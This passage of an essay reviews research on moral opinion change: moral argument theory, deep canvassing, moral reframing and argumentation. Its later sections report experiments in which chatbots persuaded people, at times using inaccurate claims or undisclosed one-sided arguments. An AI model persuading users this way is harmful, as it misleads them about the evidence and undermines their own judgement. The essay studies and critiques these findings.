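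If the pattern is right, the liberals' response is hard to call irrational. An argument about sinfulness gives someone who doesn't think sinfulness matters no reason to ban pornography, much as a deterrence study gives Kant no reason to reconsider his support for execution. The experiment can't show whether people weighed the arguments or just responded to words they liked.

### Why opinion might drift one way

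Moral argument theory, which Strimling developed with the psychologist Kimmo Eriksson and others, holds that even effects of a few points on each reader add up over decades and explain why whole societies change their morals. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) set out the theory's assumptions in *Global directions of change in moral norms*. The theory assumes that people sometimes hear arguments from others and occasionally change their minds. It also assumes that individualizing arguments can persuade almost anyone, while binding arguments persuade only "moral conservatives", who exist in every society in varying numbers. Finally, it assumes that the arguments people can use depend on the position they are defending. Fairness and liberty count in favour of allowing gay marriage, for example, while arguments against it mostly appeal to purity and authority.

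In the theory, the position with more individualizing support has the *argument advantage*. To see how that position spreads, suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and each group is split evenly on gay marriage. In a given month, one person in ten hears an argument from a randomly chosen person.

Among the 500 liberals who oppose gay marriage, 25 hear an argument from a supporter. If one in five is persuaded, 5 switch. Among the 500 liberal supporters, 25 hear an argument from an opponent. That argument appeals less to liberals, so perhaps 2 switch. Support among liberals therefore grows by 3. Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, so 5 switch each way and their overall support stays the same.

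Conservatives start to change their views later, because of the people they meet. When 70 per cent of liberals support gay marriage and conservatives are still evenly split, 60 per cent of the whole population supports it. Suppose 100 conservatives, 50 opponents and 50 supporters, each hear an argument. Of the opponents, 30 hear one in favour, and 6 of them switch. Of the supporters, 20 hear one against, and 4 of them switch. Support among these 100 conservatives rises from 50 to 52, although they weigh the arguments just as they did before.

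In general, if *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured position, and *p* is its share of the whole population, then in each period:

change in *l* = *ds* × [(1 − *l*) × *p* − (1 − *a*) × *l* × (1 − *p*)]

change in *c* = *ds* × (*p* − *c*)

Here *d* is the chance of hearing an argument (0.1 in the example), *s* is the chance that a suitable argument persuades (0.2), and *a* is the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1 (0.6). The equations imply that change is faster when the advantage is larger and when there are more liberals. They also imply that if the position starts with some supporters in both groups, it keeps spreading until everybody holds it, which is a stronger prediction than most people would make about abortion.

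### Testing the theory

In 2019 Strimling and others tested the theory on 74 moral issues that American surveys had covered over 44 years. They measured how strongly individualizing arguments favoured one side of each issue. This measure explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion had moved, while binding arguments explained very little of it.

The 2025 test covered 33 issues in 94 societies. To measure argument advantages, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of an issue, including the side they disagreed with. People in the two countries gave almost identical answers. The researchers then compared these answers with long-running international surveys. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest argument advantage and had grown fastest, with the odds nearly doubling every ten years. Across all the issues,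 the correlation between argument advantage and the speed of change was 0.63. For binding arguments it was −0.65, so opinion was moving away from the positions that binding arguments favour. Change was also faster in societies whose people rely more on individualizing concerns.

Some predictions failed. People in both countries thought individualizing arguments favoured giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this had fallen. Strimling and colleagues suggest this was because immigration had grown and people worried about its effects on jobs and services, which the theory leaves out. Their data include other failures, which they discuss less. Approval of parents beating their children had risen in the 35 countries with figures, though the arguments from harm are plainly against it.

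Most of the issues that had both a large advantage and a large change, as predicted, concern sex, marriage and the roles of men and women. Several appear twice in slightly different words, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether homosexual relations are wrong. The 33 issues therefore provide less evidence than 33 independent ones would. A general decline in traditional views of the family would produce much of the same correlation. Such a decline would follow from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people who grow up in prosperity and security come to care more about individual freedom. Strimling and colleagues reply, fairly, that nobody has used that theory to predict which norms will change fastest.

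I worry more that people rated the arguments after most of the change in opinion had happened. Someone asked in the 1950s to list arguments about homosexuality might have thought of harm to children and families and struggled to see what fairness had to do with it. If a position comes to look fair because it has won the dispute, then opinion shapes arguments as well as the other way round. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

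### Settled adults and new generations

If moral arguments change people's views, adults must sometimes change their minds. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey argued in 2020 that on most questions adults don't, and that most apparent changes are temporary fluctuations. They used surveys that the same Americans answered three times. Suppose Nadia rates her support for a policy at 4, and two years later at 6. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should be close to 6. If she has a settled view of about 5 and her answers vary around it, the third is as likely to be near 4 as near 6. For most attitudes, people's answers fit the second pattern better.

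One view is that people form their moral attitudes early and keep them, and that a society's morals change mainly because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. If so, arguments could still change moral views, but mostly among the young.

Jansson and Strimling think that moral opinion has moved too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. A rough calculation supports them on some issues. Adult life lasts about sixty years, so roughly a sixth of adults are new in any decade. If the odds of accepting homosexuality multiply by 1.9 in ten years, acceptance rises from 50 per cent to about 66. For new adults alone to produce that rise, acceptance would have to be more than 90 percentage points higher among them than among the people they replaced. Even in countries with young populations, where turnover is quicker, the gap would have to be enormous, which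 means that many adults must have changed their minds.

The same calculation gives a different result for abortion. The odds of finding it justifiable rose by about a quarter per decade, enough to take acceptance from 50 to 56 per cent. For new adults replacing those who died to account for that rise, acceptance would have to differ by around 36 points between the two groups, which is a large but possible gap. So both accounts may be right about different questions, with adults mostly settled on abortion and unusually willing to reconsider homosexuality.

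### Treating like cases alike

To explain why homosexuality was different, Kumar and May distinguish between reasoning that starts from principles, as in the argument about factory farming, and consistency reasoning, in which someone extends a firm reaction to one case to similar ones. For example, a woman who is horrified by dog fighting may turn against factory farming when a friend compares the two and she can't find a relevant difference.

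Kumar and May think reasoning from consistency between cases is harder to dodge than an argument from principle, because people can stretch a general principle to excuse whatever they like doing. They also think it explains order effects, such as people judging the switch case more harshly just after condemning the footbridge killing. But consistency requires only that the two verdicts match and doesn't determine which one should change.

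Their account of the change in attitudes to gay people depends on two facts. Sexual orientation is easy to hide, and gay people grow up in every kind of family. So as more people came out, many heterosexuals discovered that someone they already loved or admired was gay. If there was nothing wrong with this person, they reasoned, there was probably nothing wrong with gay strangers. This would explain why attitudes changed so quickly, and why the change reached adults with settled views on other things. Race is different because it is usually visible from the start, and neighbourhoods and families in countries such as the United States are often segregated.

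A mother may grow used to her son's boyfriend and warm to gay people in general without inferring anything. Kumar and May count unconscious inference as reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether she reasoned her way to her new view. It would be a sign of reasoning if people extended their acceptance to cases where they feel no warmth, or felt obliged to explain any exceptions they make.

Philosophers who study the history of moral change raise a different objection. Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against duelling, slavery and the binding of women's feet were well known long before those practices ended. Nigel Pleasants thinks slavery could end only once wage labour offered another way to run an economy. Kumar and May reply that a workable alternative is part of the argument, since it answers the objection that nothing else is possible, as good vegetarian restaurants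 do in the case against factory farming. Kumar and May add that arguments can take years to have an effect. That seems true, but it also means that a trial lasting a few weeks could never show that an argument had failed.

One example of slow change is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, a small congregation known for picketing soldiers' funerals with anti-gay signs. She argued with strangers on Twitter for years and became friends with some of them. They showed her that the church's teachings contradicted one another, and she left in 2012. She says she listened only because they were kind to her, but she might never have changed her mind without their arguments.

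## Which ways of changing minds have been shown to work?

Phelps-Roper's critics had years to win her over, but campaigners usually have a few minutes with a stranger, and that rarely achieves much. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and found that contact with a campaign had minimal effects on how people voted.

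The best-known exception is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and swaps personal stories with the voter. In 2014 an article in *Science* reported that a short conversation of this kind could have a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. The journal retracted it months later, after the first author admitted falsifying some of the details. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts how Broockman and Kalla had found the problems when they tried to repeat the work. They then ran their own trial.

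### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The trial, which Broockman and Kalla describe in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), took place in Miami, where the county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers asked voters what they thought of the law and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how this resembled what transgender people go through. The conversation took about ten minutes. With other voters, chosen at random, canvassers talked about recycling instead. Both groups had already signed up for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, so they had little reason to connect the survey questions with the visit.

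Of the 501 people who came to the door, those who had the conversation about transgender people afterwards rated their feelings towards this group about 10 points warmer on a "feeling thermometer" than those who did not. The difference was still there three months later. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

The results on the law itself are less clear. Three days and three weeks after the visit, the two groups supported it equally. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the question from the six-week survey on, a change they recorded before running that survey. The canvassed voters were then more supportive by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3. When the researchers showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws, support fell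 in both groups, but the gap between them remained.

The Miami conversations combined several ingredients, including information about who transgender people are, the voters' own stories and the canvassers' friendly manner. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested which of these mattered, in three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The first was about unauthorised immigrants and ran in the months before the 2018 midterm elections, when Donald Trump was warning voters about a migrant caravan. In the full version, canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and talked about immigrants they knew or about being immigrants themselves. They also corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported more welcoming policies. The shorter version kept only the corrections and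 arguments.

The full version reduced hostile attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over the following months, and the arguments alone had no detectable effect. An effect of 0.08 would move about three people in a hundred from one side to the other where opinion is evenly split. The 0.08 average includes people who came to the door but declined to talk, and the estimate among those who began the conversation is 0.12.

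The full conversations lasted 11 minutes and the short ones 5, so the extra time may have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in their next experiment, and that filling out the short ones with anything else would have introduced another difference. A more important gap is that nobody heard the stories without the arguments, so we don't know whether the stories would have worked alone. The experiment shows that five minutes of talking points weren't enough, but not that arguments are useless in general. The students in the meat-ethics classes did change their opinions, though they had read an article and had far longer to discuss it.

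The other two experiments returned to attitudes towards transgender people. In one, some voters exchanged stories with the canvasser and watched a video of other people's stories, while others only watched the video. Both versions had an effect of 0.08, so voters apparently don't need to tell a story of their own, although the researchers had thought that part most important in Miami. In the other, exchanging stories by telephone had an effect of 0.04. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, tested separately three uses of stories that earlier trials had combined, and they attribute the effect to "perspective-getting", hearing about the experiences of someone in the group concerned.

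All these effects are smaller than the one in Miami, which was 0.16 by the same measure, but they are the best evidence that a brief conversation between strangers can shift a contested moral attitude for months. Kalla and Broockman suggest that people resist admitting they were wrong, and that a listener who passes no judgement makes it easier to admit. This fits Phelps-Roper's account of her own change of mind, but the experiments couldn't isolate the mechanism.

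### Arguments in the other side's terms

The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested moral reframing, which means arguing from the other side's values. They reported in 2015 that conservatives were more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans, and that liberals were more favourable to military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people overcome inequality. When Feinberg and Willer asked people to persuade the other side, most appealed to their own values and hardly any used moral reframing.

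A liberal who dislikes flag-waving may feel dishonest arguing for gay marriage from patriotism, but the argument can still be a good one for the listener. If the listener thinks loyalty to the country matters, then the loyalty of many gay couples is relevant to how the country should treat them.

Later tests of reframing are less encouraging. Jansson and Strimling found that arguments tailored to conservatives persuaded them no more than arguments about harm and fairness did. Feinberg and Willer's participants gave their opinions right after reading short essays, and it is hard to find evidence that reframing has effects lasting for months, as deep canvassing does.

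### Why other people's reasons get a harder look

Canvassers and essay-writers try to lead people to a conclusion chosen in advance, whereas in a discussion between people who disagree, everyone might learn something. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning works best in such discussions. They argue that humans evolved to reason with each other, to justify themselves and decide whom to believe. In their view, people produce reasons for their own side without checking them much, and leave the checking to whoever disagrees. They are more careful with other people's reasons, since a bad argument could mislead them.

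In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and colleagues used logic problems to test whether people judge their own arguments less critically than other people's. Participants solved the problems and explained their answers, then judged explanations that supposedly came from other participants. One of these was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

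Moral questions are harder to test because there is no independent way to check the answers. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their 2017 book, Mercier and Sperber get around this with questions on which adults agree and children don't. John opens a door, not knowing that there is a tray behind it, and smashes six cups. David knocks over one cup while climbing up to take sweets when his mother is out. Most nine-year-olds in a study by Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen thought John was naughtier. When two children who disagreed talked it over, they were five times more likely to settle on David than on John. If the children had only been giving in to whoever was more stubborn, there would be no reason for them to choose David so much more often.

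Adults arguing about politics have more to lose by agreeing. Mercier and Sperber's hardest case is Omagh in Northern Ireland, where a bomb killed 29 people in 1998. The political scientists Robert Luskin and James Fishkin and two colleagues later ran a "deliberative poll" there, in which a sample of Catholic and Protestant residents discussed education policy in small groups with a moderator. The two sides didn't move further apart, even on schools that mix Catholics and Protestants. The participants changed their minds on several points, learned a good deal about the subject and found the others more open to reason than they had expected.

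Mercier and Sperber don't say how far opinions in Omagh moved. People who spend hours discussing a policy with a moderator also learn facts, and this may have changed opinions there more than the exchange of arguments did. Mercier and Sperber think discussion works best when people mainly want to get the answer right, and less well on beliefs that mark someone as a friend or an enemy. It also depends on disagreement, because in a group where everyone opposes abortion, nobody has much reason to look for flaws in an argument against it.

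Mercier and Sperber also use the campaign against the British slave trade to show that arguments can persuade a whole country. The abolitionists invented few of their arguments, but they pointed out that slavery was inconsistent with the Christianity and liberty the British were proud of. Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling around England collecting evidence about the trade, and former slaves testified to what they had seen. In Parliament, William Wilberforce cited a book that the slavers themselves relied on, which said that slaves who did lighter work had more children. He argued that if the owners were less brutal, they wouldn't need to import anyone. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The case has no comparison group, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that economics and international politics played a part. Still, it suggests why old arguments might begin to persuade people once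 someone backs them with evidence.

### Facts from a chatbot

Much of the research on persuasion by chatbot follows a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and had GPT-4 reply to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Nine such trials have now reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

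Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, compared ways of persuading people across 707 British political issues. The 76,977 participants, all adults, each talked to one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing moved opinion less than models told only to be persuasive.

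This is some evidence against the idea that people ignore facts that threaten their group and respond only to appeals to their values. But it doesn't show that deep canvassing fails. A canvasser can talk about an undocumented friend or about being judged, but a language model has no friends or past, so it must invent a story or borrow one. Many of the 707 issues also don't centre on a group of people whose experience a voter might come to understand. And the ranking is based on opinions measured as soon as the chat ended, whereas deep canvassing is of interest because its effects last.

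The objection has limits, since voters in Kalla and Broockman's experiment responded just as well to strangers' stories on video. A chatbot that showed people real stories would be a fairer test than one that imitates a canvasser. Moral reframing changes less when a chatbot does it, because the original tests also used written arguments.

The advantage of facts doesn't hold everywhere. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking models for factual information affected some models' persuasiveness more than others'. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a similar instruction was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition. Across the versions tested, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated.

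Chatbots can also move voters. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points out of 100. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by about 1.5. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

### Champions against machines

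If facts persuade, well-informed people should be able to change minds too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer AI models with human persuaders, who could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Each persuader exchanged text messages with a stranger and tried to convince them of a position on a British policy issue. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who chatted about something else.

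| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers slowed a model down and shortened its messages to match, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all conditions, the average number of claims very closely predicted how far people's views moved.

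In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This comparison is a closer test of deep canvassing than the chatbot's imitation was, but still a loose one, because the persuaders chose their own approach, had no training in the method and couldn't be seen or heard. Some of them were canvassers, but they worked for a fundraising firm.

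### What is left after some months

Most persuasion fades, so a method's immediate effect is a poor guide to its value. Few methods have been tested months later, and among those that have, the effects look much more similar in size by then.

| Method | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deep canvassing, immigration policy | 0.11 standard deviations (1 week) | 0.08 (3 to 6 months) |
| Doorstep arguments without stories | None detectable | None detectable |
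| Conversation with GPT-4o | Full effect (same day) | 36 to 42% of it (1 month) |
| Conversation with newer models | 12.9 points (same day) | 1.9 points (5 to 10 months) |
| Human persuaders, by text | 7.3 points (same day) | 0.4 points, not detectable (5 to 10 months) |

If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is a guess, then 1.9 points is about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. The lasting effect of the chatbot conversation would then be about the same as that of the doorstep conversation, although the chatbot's initial effect was several times larger. Perhaps people forget most of the 37 claims but remember a story. The comparison is only rough, because the two sets of experiments differ in country, issue and kind of participant.

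A related question is how often people would have such conversations if nobody paid them to. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a version that argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

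Four in ten people in the first group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. The people who did see it mentioned changed their views only slightly more, probably because a remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than an argument. Abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations. So the large effects in paid experiments show what happens when people argue about a moral question with a chatbot, which hardly anyone does unprompted.

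### Fifty-three people in Hong Kong

Most of the AI experiments concern policies or facts, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested moral verdicts directly in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people, mostly students, to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, or a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. Each person then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change the verdict on four of the acts, and for the other four it made small talk, for example about cats and dogs.

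The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5. The following average ratings are for the 26 people whom the chatbot argued with in both directions and who came back after two weeks.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
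| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that brief conversations changed people's moral values in both directions and that the changes lasted.

The design makes this hard to establish because of regression to the mean. Suppose a student's settled view of the teacher is about 6, but any one answer might be anywhere from 4 to 8. If the student first says 8, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if the student says 4, it argues for strictness. Either way, the next answer will probably be closer to 6, so the chatbot will seem to have succeeded even if the student ignored it. The effect doesn't show up in the small-talk row because that row averages students who started high with those who started low, and their shifts cancel out.

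The researchers saw the problem and split the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Immediately after the conversation, the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly, but neither group of small-talk ratings had. So the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high small-talk ratings fell significantly without any argument, which is regression to the mean. The researchers find it reassuring that the persuaded ratings stayed where the chatbot had left them. But if the small-talk ratings were catching up, part of the difference was disappearing. A proper test of a lasting effect would compare how much the persuaded and small-talk ratings changed in total, from before the conversation to two weeks after it. The researchers compare only the change during the conversation and the change after it. Their claim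 that the effect grew stronger has the same weakness.

The study also had no group that discussed the act with a neutral chatbot. Five minutes of thinking about a teacher with a ruler might soften a harsh first verdict without any persuasion. The results also concern minor wrongs, which the researchers picked because people rated them near the middle of the scale. Moving someone's rating of a selfish footballer by a point is a much smaller change than changing their mind about abortion.

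### Persuading people and giving them good reasons

The Hong Kong chatbot was supposed to bring up foreseeable harm and the duties of someone's role to make people stricter, and motives and the pressure of the situation to make them more lenient. These are all legitimate considerations, and a person who had overlooked one of them might rightly change a verdict. But the chatbot chose which ones to raise based on the direction it had to push people, and it didn't tell them that.

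An open conversation with a chatbot about basic income also moved both supporters and opponents away from their own side. Perhaps the truth lies somewhere in between and both groups came closer to it, but the chatbot would have argued the same way even if it didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI models talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which the models talked people into them.

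A long list of facts is weaker evidence than it seems when the speaker chose a side in advance. Suppose a model can find thirty true and relevant claims for either side of a dispute. Hearing thirty claims for one side is then equally likely whether that side is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the length of the list is not evidence for that side. A single claim can still be a good reason, for instance if it addresses what made someone doubt the official account of an event. But people who change their views more when they hear more claims may be treating a one-sided selection as a fair sample.

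Many of the claims aren't true either. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were more accurate than not, but the instructions and training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Making false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. It's more likely that accuracy fell because a model that has to produce a great many claims runs out of good ones.

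People in the 2026 experiments didn't notice inaccurate claims. These were about as strongly linked as accurate ones to persuasion and to people's sense of having learned a lot. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This is understandable, since few people can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. But if accuracy made so little difference, people can't have been responding to the quality of the evidence.

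Stories raise a similar problem, because a true and moving story does not show how common such cases are. A canvasser's account of an immigrant friend may tell a voter something true and important about what a deportation does to a family. A rival campaign could send someone whose brother was killed by an unauthorised immigrant, and that story might be just as true and moving. Kalla and Broockman say that their theory takes no position on what the stories contain.

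One sign that a method gives people good reasons is that it works better for stronger arguments or better conclusions. Discussion moved the nine-year-olds towards blaming David much more often than towards blaming John, and Paxton's readers found a strong argument about incest more persuasive than a weak one. For adults and contested questions, nobody can say in advance which conclusion is better, but researchers can still check whether a new opinion survives the other side's reply. The Miami voters kept most of their change in opinion after watching an attack advertisement. Among people who had talked to a chatbot, about a seventh of the effect was left after five to ten months of ordinary life, in which they could have heard counterarguments or forgotten what they had read.
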